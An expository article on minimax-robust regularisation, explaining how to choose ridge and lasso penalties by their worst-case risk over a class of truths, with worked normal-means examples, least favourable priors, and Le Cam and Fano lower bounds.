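# Minimax-robust regularisation: choosing a penalty by its worst case over a class of problems

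## Penalties, risk and the worst case

Regularisation is a family of statistical methods for estimating many unknown quantities from noisy data. The statistician chooses the values that minimise the sum of two terms: their misfit to the data and a penalty, which is set before the data arrive and is larger for some values than for others. Most penalties favour small or simple values. The right form and weight for the penalty depend on facts about the true values that the statistician doesn't know. In minimax-robust regularisation, the statistician specifies a set of possible truths, works out each penalty's worst-case error, meaning its largest expected error over that set, and chooses the penalty for which this error is smallest.

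### Estimators and their errors

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at something unknown. For example, we could estimate the temperature by averaging five thermometer readings, by using only the first reading, or by always guessing 20 degrees whatever the thermometers show. To compare estimators, we need a loss, which is a number that measures how bad a guess is. The usual choice is squared error, the square of the difference between the guess and the truth, added up over all the unknowns if there are several.

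An estimator's loss depends partly on chance, because the same rule can give a different guess when applied to fresh readings. Its risk is the expected loss over the noise in the data, with the truth held fixed. A rule that always guesses 20 degrees has zero risk in a room at 20 degrees and an enormous risk in a furnace. Risk is therefore a function of the truth rather than a single number, and this causes most of the difficulty of the subject.

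Under squared error, risk equals variance plus the square of the bias. Bias is the gap between the truth and the estimator's average estimate, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. An estimator that always gives the same answer has no variance but is usually badly biased. Averaging the readings of five sound thermometers gives an unbiased estimate with some variance.

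Linear regression predicts an outcome from several measured variables, each with an unknown coefficient. The standard estimator is least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, no other unbiased estimator that is linear in the data has a smaller variance. However, *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) points out that least variance among unbiased estimators does not imply least mean squared error. A biased estimator can reduce the variance by more than its squared bias adds to the error.

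### Two standard penalties

Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, set out to make that trade deliberately. Their data came from chemical and engineering processes in which the measured variables moved together, and least squares then tends to produce huge coefficients that make no physical sense. Their remedy was to minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

where y holds the outcomes, X the measured variables and β the coefficients, and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients (the squared length of β). The number λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 there is no penalty and the answer is least squares. As λ rises the variance falls and the bias grows, until in the limit every estimate is zero. There is an equivalent way to put this: among all coefficient vectors as long as the ridge estimate, none fits the data better.

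The other standard penalty replaces the squares with absolute values. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso*, proposed minimising the squared misfit while keeping the sum of the absolute coefficients below a constant, which amounts to adding λ times that sum as a penalty. The lasso tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero, so it selects variables as well as shrinking coefficients, whereas ridge regression only shrinks them.

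### Ten unknown means

The difference is easiest to see in the normal-means model, the simplest setting in which penalties do anything interesting. There are d unknown numbers θ₁, …, θ_d, and the statistician observes each of them once, with Gaussian noise:

xᵢ = θᵢ + σzᵢ,

where the zᵢ are independent draws from the standard bell curve and σ² is the noise variance. Regression reduces to this model when the columns of X are uncorrelated and of unit length. The least-squares coefficients then play the part of the xᵢ.

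Here a penalised fit works on one coordinate at a time. With the quadratic penalty, the t that minimises (xᵢ − t)² + λt² is xᵢ/(1 + λ), so every raw estimate shrinks by the same factor. With the absolute-value penalty, the t that minimises (xᵢ − t)² + λ|t| is λ/2 closer to zero than xᵢ, or exactly zero if xᵢ is within λ/2 of zero. This is called soft thresholding. For example, a quadratic penalty of strength 1 turns raw estimates of 4 and 0.5 into 2 and 0.25, and an absolute-value penalty of strength 2 turns them into 3 and 0.

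Suppose ten schools try a tutoring programme. The mean θᵢ is the programme's true effect in school i, and each school supplies one measurement of it with noise variance 1. With the quadratic penalty, the risk depends on θ through ‖θ‖², the sum of the ten squared effects. A value of 0 means that the programme has no effect in any school. A value of 10 could mean an effect of 1 in every school, equal to the noise standard deviation, or an effect of about 3.2 in one school and none in the others. At 40, the root-mean-square effect is twice the noise standard deviation.

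Noise makes the raw measurements too long a vector on average. The expected value of ‖x‖² is ‖θ‖² + 10, which is why pulling the estimates towards zero has a chance of helping. To find out how much it helps, write c for the shrinkage factor 1/(1 + λ). Each estimate cxᵢ has variance c², and ten of them contribute 10c². The average guess for school i is cθᵢ, which misses the truth by (1 − c)θᵢ, and the squares of these misses add up to (1 − c)²‖θ‖². Together:

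risk = 10c² + (1 − c)²‖θ‖².

The general formula of Hoerl and Kennard gives the same expression when the variables are uncorrelated and on a common scale. Strengths of 0, 1 and 9 correspond to shrinkage factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and lead to these risks:

| Strength λ | Risk | ‖θ‖² = 0 | ‖θ‖² = 10 | ‖θ‖² = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 + ‖θ‖²/4 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 + 0.81‖θ‖² | 0.1 | 8.2 | 32.5 |

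Each strength is the best of the three in one column. If the programme does nothing, strength 9 is nearly perfect, with a hundredth of the risk of the raw measurements. If the effects are large, the same penalty is a disaster, because it cuts real effects to a tenth of their size. The changeovers come at ‖θ‖² of about 4.3, where strength 1 overtakes strength 9, and at 30, where no penalty overtakes strength 1. (These are averages. Without a penalty the loss in a single data set has a standard deviation of about 4.5 around its mean of 10, so one trial would say little about which strength was better.)

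Adding more strengths to the table wouldn't produce an overall winner, because strength λ beats no penalty exactly when ‖θ‖² is below 10(1 + 2/λ). Even a strength of 0.01 loses once ‖θ‖² passes 2,010. Hoerl and Kennard proved that for every θ, some positive strength has a lower risk than least squares. But that strength depends on θ, and no single strength works for every θ.

The statistician could estimate ‖θ‖² from the data by subtracting 10 from ‖x‖², then choose the penalty strength to match. This estimate is right on average, but when the true value is 10 its standard deviation is almost 8, which is too large to tell the columns of the table apart reliably. More data doesn't necessarily help. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026), by economists at Cornell University, studies regressions in which the true coefficients lie so near the penalty's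 target that noise and signal stay comparable as the sample grows. In that setting the statistician can estimate the variances ever more precisely but never the distance from the target, so the paper uses two older ideas for choosing λ, which are to average the risk over the possible truths or to look at its maximum.

### Classes and criteria

Both ideas require us to specify a class, which is the set of possible truths over which a guarantee should hold. In the school example, a natural class is every θ with ‖θ‖² no greater than some limit, called the bound. A class can also consist of data distributions, when the concern is the noise or the sampling and not only the size of the effects. The worst-case risk of an estimator is its largest risk in the class.

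For all three strengths, the risk never falls as ‖θ‖² rises, so the worst case occurs at the largest ‖θ‖² in the class. The best strength depends on this limit, even when the data are the same. If the statistician is confident that ‖θ‖² is at most 10, the worst-case risks for strengths 0, 1 and 9 are 10, 5 and 8.2, so strength 1 is best. If the limit is 40, the risks are 10, 12.5 and 32.5, and no penalty is best. If the limit is 4, strength 9 is slightly better than strength 1, with a worst-case risk of 3.34 compared with 3.5.

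If the size of the coefficients has no limit, every positive strength has an infinite worst case, so the worst-case criterion rules out any penalty. Hoerl and Kennard noted that a non-zero strength seems to need an upper bound on the squared length of the coefficients, but added that real coefficients are never infinite and that a user should be able to find a helpful value in practice. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* also arrives at zero strength for an unbounded class. Its version of ridge regression can shrink towards any reference vector, not just zero, and the bound then limits how far the truth lies from that reference. It is probably better to think of any bound this way, as an expression of how much the statistician trusts the guess built into the penalty.

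The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can reach over the class, and an estimator that reaches it is minimax. The idea goes back to the mathematician Abraham Wald. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds that a 1939 paper by Wald already contained loss, risk and minimax solutions, though not always under those names. Wald developed them through the 1940s into a general theory of statistical decisions, whose final form drew partly on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. The theory treats estimation as a game in which the statistician chooses an estimator, an opponent called Nature chooses the truth, and Nature wins an amount equal to the statistician's risk. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, applied theorems about such two-person games to show that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions.

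One alternative to minimax is to minimise the Bayes risk, which is the risk averaged over a prior, a probability distribution over the truths in the class. Suppose that ‖θ‖² is at most 40, and that past experience suggests a 95 per cent chance that the programme does nothing (‖θ‖² = 0) and a 5 per cent chance that ‖θ‖² equals 40. The average of ‖θ‖² is then 2. The risks in the table are straight-line functions of ‖θ‖², so putting 2 into their formulas gives the Bayes risks.

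A third criterion uses regret, the risk of a choice minus the risk of the best choice for the actual truth. If the programme does nothing, using no penalty has a regret of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, because strength 9 was available and would have been almost free of error. If ‖θ‖² is 40, strength 1 has a regret of 12.5 − 10 = 2.5. The minimax-regret choice is the one whose largest regret over the class is smallest. For the class with ‖θ‖² at most 40, and with only the three strengths to choose from, the criteria compare as follows:

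| Strength λ | Worst-case risk | Bayes risk under the prior above | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 32.5 | 1.72 | 22.5 |

The worst-case criterion selects a penalty of strength 0, the Bayes criterion selects strength 9, and regret selects strength 1. The class, the noise and the candidates are the same in every column, so the choices differ only because the criteria differ. An estimator is dominated if some rival has a risk at least as low for every truth and lower for some. Almost everyone agrees to discard dominated options, but none of the three strengths dominates another, so this test eliminates none of them. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, writes that there is "no clearly best way" to choose among undominated options, and whether guarding against the worst case is a sensible way remains in dispute.

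The prior also matters a great deal. If all its weight sits on truths with ‖θ‖² = 40, the Bayes risks of the three strengths equal their worst-case risks of 10, 12.5 and 32.5, the lowest of which is 10. No other prior on the class can raise this minimum, because using no penalty has a risk of 10 everywhere. A prior that makes the lowest Bayes risk among the available estimators as high as possible is called least favourable.

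The table includes only three penalty strengths. On the class with ‖θ‖² at most 40, a strength of 0.25 has a worst-case risk of 8, which is lower than that of any strength in the table. The formula for this strength is ten divided by the limit on ‖θ‖². On the class with a limit of 10, the same formula gives a strength of 1, whose worst-case risk of 5 is the lowest for any fixed strength. But minimax risk is defined over all estimators, including rules that threshold the data or otherwise transform it nonlinearly, which no quadratic penalty can reproduce. A worst case of 5 therefore shows only that the minimax risk is no higher than 5. Showing how much lower it might be requires an argument about all possible estimators at once.

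## Proving that no other estimator has a better worst case

The standard proof that an estimator is minimax covers all other estimators at once by replacing the worst case with an average.

### The argument from averages

Write R(θ, δ) for the risk of an estimator δ when the truth is θ, and take any prior π on the class. The maximum of a set of numbers is at least as large as any average of them, so the worst-case risk of δ is at least its Bayes risk under π. That Bayes risk is in turn at least r(π), the lowest Bayes risk that any estimator has under π. Together:

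max over θ of R(θ, δ) ≥ average of R(θ, δ) under π ≥ r(π).

Since δ could be any estimator, the minimax risk is at least r(π). This bound is useful because r(π) can be calculated. Under squared error, the estimator with the lowest Bayes risk (the Bayes estimator) is the posterior mean, the average of θ after Bayes' theorem has updated the prior with the data.

An estimator whose worst-case risk is exactly r(π) is minimax, because no estimator can have a lower worst case. If such an estimator exists, the prior π is also least favourable, because r of any other prior can't exceed the minimax risk, which equals r(π). *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) takes this theorem from a textbook by Lehmann and Casella, along with a corollary that is often easier to use. A Bayes estimator with the same risk at every truth is minimax, because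 its average risk equals its largest risk. The risk doesn't have to be constant everywhere, as long as the prior puts all its weight on truths where the risk of its Bayes estimator is at its maximum.

Sometimes no single prior does the job but a sequence of priors does, and the recipe in *Minimax risk in the Normal means model* allows for this. Take the ten schools again, with noise variance 1 and no limit on the effects. The raw measurements have a risk of 10 at every truth. If each effect has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the lowest Bayes risk is 10τ²/(1 + τ²), which is 9 for τ² = 9, 9.9 for τ² = 99, and approaches 10 as τ² grows. So no estimator has a worst case below 10, and the raw measurements are minimax. (They are also dominated: the James–Stein estimator has a lower risk at every truth. Being minimax doesn't guarantee that an estimator is undominated.)

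The same proof does not work for the bounded class, where ‖θ‖² is at most 10, if the prior is Gaussian with τ² = 1. The proof requires a prior that puts all its probability on the class, but under this one ‖θ‖² averages 10 and is above 10 about 44 per cent of the time. The best quadratic penalty's worst-case risk and the prior's lowest Bayes risk are both 5, but this match does not establish the minimax risk.

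### When a matching prior exists

The proof says what to do with a matching prior, but it doesn't say that there is one. Put in symbols, with "inf" for the greatest lower bound and "sup" for the least upper bound, the argument from averages gives

sup over π of inf over δ of r(π, δ) ≤ inf over δ of sup over π of r(π, δ),

where r(π, δ) is the Bayes risk of δ under π. The right-hand side is the minimax risk, because the prior that is worst for a given δ simply piles its weight on the worst truths. In Wald's game, the left-hand side is the result if Nature has to announce a prior before the statistician picks an estimator, and the right-hand side is the result if the statistician has to announce first. Moving second is never a disadvantage. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which it is no advantage either, so that the two sides are equal.

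*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) gives the classical result that, for a finite class, the smallest worst-case risk equals the largest Bayes risk over all priors, and a least favourable prior exists, as long as the statistician may randomise. Without randomisation the result can fail. Suppose the truth is either A or B, there are no data, and a wrong guess has a loss of 1. Any fixed guess has a worst case of 1, but under every prior some guess has an expected loss of at most ½. Guessing by coin toss restores equality, because its expected loss is ½ under both truths. Under squared error, randomisation is unnecessary because replacing a random estimate by its average never increases the risk.

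For an infinite class, the lower bounds obtained from priors can all fall short of the best achievable worst case. Suppose the truth can be any positive whole number, the guess is also a whole number, and the loss is 1 if the guess is smaller than the truth and 0 otherwise. For any prior, a large enough guess has an expected loss as close to 0 as we like, so no prior gives a lower bound above 0. But for any guessing rule, randomised or not, there are truths so large that the rule almost certainly guesses too low, so its worst-case expected loss is 1.

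Convexity and some form of closedness or boundedness usually rule out such cases. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016), which treats classes of data distributions, uses Sion's minimax theorem to exchange the order. It assumes that the class is convex and closed, the loss is bounded, the data take finitely many values, and the set of achievable risks is closed. Even when the two sides are equal, there may be no prior that attains the value. *Quantum Minimax Theorem* (2014) proves, for the more general setting of quantum measurements, that a least favourable prior exists when the loss is continuous, and gives a discontinuous loss for which the two sides are equal but no prior is least favourable. Vimalajeewa, DasGupta and colleagues point out in *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage for Signals with Low SNR* that unbounded classes typically have no least favourable prior, and give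 the unrestricted normal mean as an example. The argument for the ten unrestricted effects needed a sequence of priors for this reason.

### Estimating a proportion

The constant-risk version is at its neatest for a proportion. Suppose that k of n pupils pass an exam, each passing independently with unknown probability p, and that we want to estimate p under squared error. Consider estimates of the form (k + a)/(n + 2a), which add a imaginary passes and a imaginary failures to the data. The variance is np(1 − p)/(n + 2a)² and the bias is a(1 − 2p)/(n + 2a). Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the risk is

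[a² + (n − 4a²)p(1 − p)]/(n + 2a)².

The term in p vanishes when 4a² = n, that is, when a = √n/2. The estimate is then

(k + √n/2)/(n + √n),

with a risk of 1/(4(1 + √n)²) whatever the value of p. It is also the posterior mean under the Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior, whose density is proportional to [p(1 − p)] raised to the power √n/2 − 1. It is therefore a Bayes estimator with constant risk, which makes it minimax and makes the prior least favourable.

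The minimax estimate also minimises the sum of the negative log-likelihood, −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p), and the penalty −(√n/2) log[p(1 − p)]. This penalty is smallest at p = ½ and becomes infinite at 0 and 1. Its multiplier is √n/2 rather than the √n/2 − 1 in the prior's density because a penalised estimate is the peak of a posterior, while the Bayes estimate is a posterior mean. When n = 4, for example, the least favourable prior is flat, but the penalty's multiplier is 1.

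With 100 pupils the estimate is (k + 5)/110, and its risk is 0.00207 everywhere. The raw proportion k/n has a risk of p(1 − p)/100, which peaks at 0.0025 when p is one half. So the penalty improves the worst case by about 17 per cent. The cost falls on the other values of p:

| True p | Risk of raw proportion | Risk of minimax estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
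| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The raw proportion does better whenever p is more than about 0.21 from one half, and much better near 0 or 1. The minimax estimate's advantage shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 pupils, it improves the worst case by only 2 per cent and does better only when p is within about 0.07 of one half. I think few people would choose the minimax estimate's flat risk curve unless they had good reason to expect p to be near one half.

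The prior is Nature's best strategy, but it would also be a strange opinion to hold about p before the exam, because it depends on the sample size. Its standard deviation around one half is about 0.15 when n = 100 and about 0.05 when n = 10,000. Planning to examine more pupils shouldn't make anyone more confident that half of them will pass.

The least favourable prior also depends on the loss. If we divide the squared error by p(1 − p), so that errors count for more when p is near 0 or 1, the raw proportion has a constant risk of 1/n. It is also the Bayes estimator for a uniform prior, so it is minimax without a penalty. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* finds the same switch to a uniform prior when estimating how common a gene variant is. Vimalajeewa and colleagues conclude that least favourable priors are too specific to each problem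 for intuition about them to carry over to others.

### One mean in a known interval

Estimating a bounded Gaussian mean is closer to the problem of the ten schools. Suppose we have one measurement x, equal to θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and θ lies in [−m, m]. A quadratic penalty gives the estimate cx, whose risk c² + (1 − c)²θ² is largest at the ends of the interval. This worst-case risk, c² + (1 − c)²m², is smallest at c = m²/(1 + m²), which corresponds to a penalty strength of λ = 1/m². The best worst-case risk of any linear estimator is m²/(1 + m²), or 0.5 when m = 1.

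A nonlinear competitor can be derived from a prior chosen to make θ hard to estimate. On a short interval from −m to m, a natural choice is to put probability one half on each end. After observing x, the odds on m against −m are e^(2mx) to 1, so the posterior mean is m tanh(mx), an S-shaped curve that flattens out at ±m. By symmetry, this estimator's risk is the same at both ends. If the risk is no higher anywhere between them, the prior puts all its probability on the values of θ where the risk is greatest, and the theorem applies.

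Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that the prior with equal weight on −m and m is least favourable when the interval [−m, m] is at most about two noise standard deviations wide. They also proved that the Bayes estimator for that prior is then the only minimax estimator. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) gives the limit as m ≈ 1.0567, with m in noise standard deviations. Beyond it, the estimator's risk in the middle of the interval exceeds its risk at the ends, so moving some probability to the middle raises the Bayes risk. For m between 1.4 and 1.6, a prior on −m, 0 and m is least favourable if the weight at 0 is chosen correctly.

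At m = 1 the minimax estimate is tanh(x), and the exact minimax risk is 0.450. *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean* (Dou and van Eeden, 2009) reports the same result as a gain of about 55 per cent over the raw measurement, whose risk is 1. The best linear estimator, x/2, has a worst case of 0.5, about 11 per cent higher than the minimax risk. The minimax rule shrinks a measurement of 0.5 less than the linear rule does, to 0.46 rather than 0.25. It shrinks a measurement of 4 more, to 0.999 rather than 2, which is outside the interval. But tanh(x) doesn't dominate the linear rule, because at θ = 0 its risk is 0.39 and the linear rule's is 0.25.

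We can also work backwards to a penalty. The t that minimises (x − t)² plus

(1 + t) log(1 + t) + (1 − t) log(1 − t) − t²

is tanh(x). Close to zero this penalty is about t⁴/6, which is almost flat, and its slope becomes infinite at ±1. So it leaves small estimates nearly alone and resists those near the edge of the interval. A quadratic penalty spreads its resistance more evenly, and that is where it loses in the worst case.

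In *Minimax Estimation of the Mean of a Normal Distribution*, Bickel (1981) showed that for long intervals the minimax risk is 1 − π²/m² plus a remainder that vanishes faster than 1/m². The best linear risk is close to 1 − 1/m². Knowing the interval therefore reduces the worst-case risk about ten times as much for the best nonlinear estimator as for the best linear one, although both reductions are tiny when m is large. Bickel also found that the least favourable prior has density approximately (1/m)cos²(πθ/2m), which is highest in the middle of the interval and falls to zero at the ends. Values near the ends are easier to estimate because the statistician can rule out everything beyond the endpoint.

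This smooth curve is only an approximation. In many bounded problems with a single unknown, including this one, the least favourable prior sits on a finite number of separate points. *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) traces this result to work by Ghosh and by Kempthorne. It holds because the prior can put weight only where the risk of its Bayes estimator is highest, and a sufficiently smooth curve that isn't constant can reach its maximum at only finitely many points on a bounded interval. Algorithms can search for the points and their weights, but for most values of m there is no simple formula.

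### What linear estimators lose

Quadratic penalties would be a poor choice if the gap between linear and nonlinear estimators could grow without limit. For one bounded mean it can't:

| m | Best linear worst case | Minimax risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.199 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.692 | 0.556 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.998 | about 0.98 | 1.02 |

The ratio is near 1 for short intervals, where any sensible estimator stays close to zero, and for long ones, where the bound hardly matters. Ibragimov and Hasminskii showed in 1984 that the largest ratio over all m is finite, as Cai (2012) recounts in *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation*. Donoho, Liu and MacGibbon (1990) then proved in *Minimax Risk Over Hyperrectangles, and Implications* that it is at most 1.25.

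Donoho and colleagues also extended the result to many unknowns. If each θᵢ has its own limit, |θᵢ| ≤ mᵢ, the class is a box. The limits and the noise are independent across coordinates, so the problem splits into separate bounded means and the factor of 1.25 still holds. They then considered a larger family, the quadratically convex classes, for which the set of vectors of squares (θ₁², θ₂², …) is convex. This family includes balls and ellipsoids. If such a class is also closed, bounded and symmetric in each coordinate, they showed that its best linear worst case equals the best linear worst case on the hardest box inside it. A nonlinear estimator can improve on the linear worst case for that box by at most a factor of 1.25, and the whole class is at least as hard as the box, so the same limit applies to the whole class.

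For the ten schools, the class with ‖θ‖² at most 10 contains the box in which every effect lies between −1 and 1. Setting each effect independently to −1 or 1 with equal probability gives a prior on the class whose lowest Bayes risk is 10 × 0.450 = 4.5. A quadratic penalty of strength 1 has a worst case of 5, so the minimax risk is between 4.5 and 5, and the penalty's worst case is within about 11 per cent of the best possible. For the limit of 40, where the best quadratic penalty has a worst case of 8, the general factor shows that no estimator can have a worst case below 6.4. I think this is the best worst-case argument for ridge regression, because on a ball, someone who knows the limit and sets the strength accordingly loses little by not using a more elaborate estimator. Pinsker's theorem shows that on ellipsoids even this loss disappears as the noise shrinks.

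The guarantee depends on the shape of the class. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute effects instead of the sum of their squares, the class is not quadratically convex, and nonlinear estimators can outperform the best linear one by an arbitrarily large factor. Cai explains that a linear estimator has the same worst case over such a class as over the smallest quadratically convex class containing it, so linear estimators can't use the information that the effects are concentrated in a few places.

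### Lower bounds from a few hypotheses

In most problems nobody can find the least favourable prior or calculate its Bayes risk. But any prior gives a valid lower bound, so we can choose one that makes the calculation easy, usually a uniform prior on a finite set of truths. We can then simplify further by passing from estimation to testing, as Oechtering does in *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning*. If the chosen truths are all at least 2δ apart, an estimate less than δ from the true one is nearer to it than to any other, so a good estimator would also be a good test of which truth produced the data. So if every test has an error probability of at least q, every estimator has a squared-error risk of at least qδ² at one of the truths.

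Le Cam's method uses two truths. The smallest average error probability of any test between them is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two data distributions give to the same event. The minimax risk is therefore at least

(δ²/2)(1 − TV).

The bound depends on the distance between the two truths. Moving them further apart makes the error from confusing them larger but less likely. For a single Gaussian mean with noise variance 1 and truths at −δ and δ, the bound is greatest at δ ≈ 1.19, where it is 0.166. With n measurements it becomes 0.166/n. The exact minimax risk for an unrestricted mean is 1/n, so the bound has the right dependence on n but is too small by a factor of about six.

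For the mean in [−1, 1], placing the truths at the ends gives a lower bound of 0.159, although the exact Bayes risk under the same prior is 0.450. The bound is weaker because the reduction to testing counts an error only when it exceeds δ, and then counts it as exactly δ. Total variation (TV) can also be hard to calculate for many observations. Scarlett, in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, lists Pinsker's inequality as one way round this, by which TV is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how easily data distinguish two distributions. For independent observations, D adds up. In the Gaussian example with truths at ±1/(2√n), this gives a lower bound of 1/(16n), which is easier to derive but weaker still.

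Two truths can't reveal how difficulty grows with the number of unknowns. They lie on a single line, so for ten unrestricted means Le Cam's bound is still 0.166, when the minimax risk is 10. Fano's method uses M truths instead. By an inequality of the information theorist Robert Fano, the probability of picking the wrong one is at least

1 − (I + log 2)/log M,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the data reveal about which truth is correct. The aim is to pack in so many truths, so close together, that the data can't tell them apart.

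In d dimensions, a ball of radius 4δ holds at least 2^d points that are 2δ or more apart, and with noise variance 1 the mutual information I is at most 8δ². Setting δ² to about 0.043d makes 8δ² half of log M, and the lower bound is then about 0.022d when d is large. This bound is proportional to d, like the true minimax risk, but about 46 times smaller. With ten means, the log 2 in the formula still matters, and the bound is only 0.17, barely better than the bound from two truths.

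The results are more impressive when an exact answer is unavailable and the main question is the rate. When the unknown is a function with α derivatives, in a suitable sense, Cai gives the rate of the minimax risk as n^(−2α/(1+2α)). With two derivatives, ten times as much data cuts the risk by a factor of about 6.3 instead of 10. A lower bound of Fano's type shows that no estimator can improve on this rate.

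Neither Le Cam's method nor Fano's produces an estimator, and neither is precise enough to choose between penalties whose worst-case risks differ by a constant factor. On the class of ten effects with ‖θ‖² at most 10, penalty strengths of 0 and 1 have worst-case risks of 10 and 5, while both methods give lower bounds of about 0.17.

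## Setting the strength of a quadratic penalty

For the ten schools, the best fixed strength was ten divided by the bound on ‖θ‖². This is a special case of a formula for any number of means, any noise variance and any bound.

### One bound for all the coefficients

Take d unknown means, each measured once with noise variance σ². Let the class be the ball of radius R, which contains every θ with ‖θ‖² at most R². A quadratic penalty of strength λ multiplies each measurement by c = 1/(1 + λ), so its risk is

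dσ²c² + (1 − c)²‖θ‖².

The second term grows with ‖θ‖², so the worst case lies on the surface of the ball, where ‖θ‖² = R². Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives dσ²c = (1 − c)R². Since λ = (1 − c)/c, the minimax strength is

λ = dσ²/R²,

and its worst-case risk is dσ²R²/(dσ² + R²).

The strength is the total noise variance divided by the largest total signal in the class. The worst-case risk is always below both dσ², which is the risk without a penalty, and R², which is the worst case of setting every estimate to zero. When dσ² and R² are equal, the penalty halves them. When one is much smaller than the other, the penalty hardly improves on the simpler of the two rules. With ten means and noise variance 1, the formula agrees with the earlier figures:

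| Limit on ‖θ‖² | Minimax strength | Worst-case risk | Best worst case among strengths 0, 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.86 | 3.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 8 | 10 |

The exact strength isn't critical. With the limit at 10, strengths of 0.5 and 2 both have a worst case of 5.56, only 11 per cent above the minimum.

Shrinking some coordinates more than others doesn't lower a linear estimator's worst-case risk over a ball. The worst-case true vector lies entirely along the coordinate that the estimator shrinks most, so shrinking the others less adds variance without reducing that bias.

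### Ridge regression with estimated noise

In a regression, the covariates (the measured variables) may be correlated, and the noise may be larger for some observations than for others. Standard large-sample theory does not help in choosing λ in this setting. If λ stays fixed as the number of observations n grows, the total misfit increasingly outweighs the penalty, and ridge regression has the same limiting distribution as least squares.

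*A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* avoids this by letting the strength grow in proportion to n, while the true coefficients β approach the penalty's target β₀ at the rate 1/√n. Write κ for λ/n and b for √n(β − β₀). The scaled error √n(β̂ − β) of the ridge estimate β̂ is then approximately Gaussian, with

mean −κ(S + κI)⁻¹b and variance (S + κI)⁻¹Ω(S + κI)⁻¹.

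Here I is the identity matrix, S is the matrix of average squares and products of the covariates, and Ω is the limiting variance of 1/√n times the sum of covariate times error. With a single covariate, the mean is −κb/(S + κ) and the variance is Ω/(S + κ)².

The matrix Ω allows for errors that are correlated over time or more variable at some values of the covariates, unlike the textbook case. Suppose that a single covariate has a standard normal distribution and that the errors have an average variance of 1. Ω is 1 if every error has the same variance, but 3 if each error's variance equals the square of its covariate, because the errors are then most variable at the observations with the most influence on the slope.

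The paper measures performance by excess prediction risk, the expected squared error in predicting a new outcome minus the error of an oracle that knows β. If the covariates are uncorrelated and have a common variance s, this is approximately

(1/n) · s/(s + κ)² · [κ²‖b‖² + trace(Ω)],

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For each of the paper's two criteria, the maximum over all b no longer than some bound B and the average over a prior, the best strength has a closed form, into which the statistician puts estimates of s and Ω:

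minimax: λ = n · trace(Ω)/(sB²)

average risk: λ = n · trace(Ω)/(s · prior mean of ‖b‖²).

If the errors are independent with equal variance σ², trace(Ω) is dσ²s. Bounding ‖b‖² by B² also bounds ‖β − β₀‖² by R² = B²/n, so the minimax formula is again dσ²/R². In the single-covariate example, the uneven errors triple the penalty strength.

The two formulas are the same except that the minimax one uses the largest possible ‖b‖² and the average-risk one uses its mean. Since a mean can't exceed a maximum, the minimax strength is never greater than the average-risk strength for a prior on the same ball. Guarding against the worst case leads to a lighter penalty because the worst case is a long coefficient vector, which the penalty shrinks too much. For a uniform prior over the ball, the average-risk strength is 1.2 times the minimax strength with ten coefficients and three times with one. As B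 grows, the minimax strength falls to zero, which agrees with the earlier result that an unbounded class rules out any penalty.

With correlated covariates, the worst case depends on the direction of b as well as its length. Any set of covariates can be rotated into uncorrelated directions with different variances. In a direction with variance s, each unit of ‖b‖² adds κ²s/(s + κ)² to the scaled risk, which for a given κ is largest when s = κ. The penalty barely shrinks estimates in directions with much larger variances, and errors in directions with much smaller variances hardly affect predictions. The worst b lies entirely along the direction that adds the most risk, which can change with κ. The paper gives no general closed form for this case. It recommends calculating the worst case over a grid of strengths, like the grid that standard software already uses for cross-validation, which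 chooses the strength that best predicts held-out observations.

For example, with two directions of variance 1.5 and 0.5, noise variance 1 in both, and B² = 2, the minimax κ is about 0.87. At this value the risk is the same whether b lies along one direction or the other. If both variances were 1, the minimax κ would be 1. Under a prior that treats all directions alike and has a mean ‖b‖² of 2, the κ that minimises average risk is 1 in both cases. So with correlated covariates the two criteria can disagree even when the bound B² equals the prior mean of ‖b‖².

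### The simulations

The simplest of the paper's three simulations has ten uncorrelated covariates of variance 1, noise variance 1 and a vector b whose entries all equal 1. This is the ten-schools problem at ‖θ‖² = 10 in another form. The approximation gives an excess risk of 5/n for ridge regression with κ = 1, and 10/n for least squares. The simulation used 2,000 data sets at each of six sample sizes from 500 to 3,000. The median κ from the minimax formula was about 0.99 where reported. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, had an excess risk about 20 per cent higher, and the strengths it chose varied widely over a grid from 0.001 to 5.

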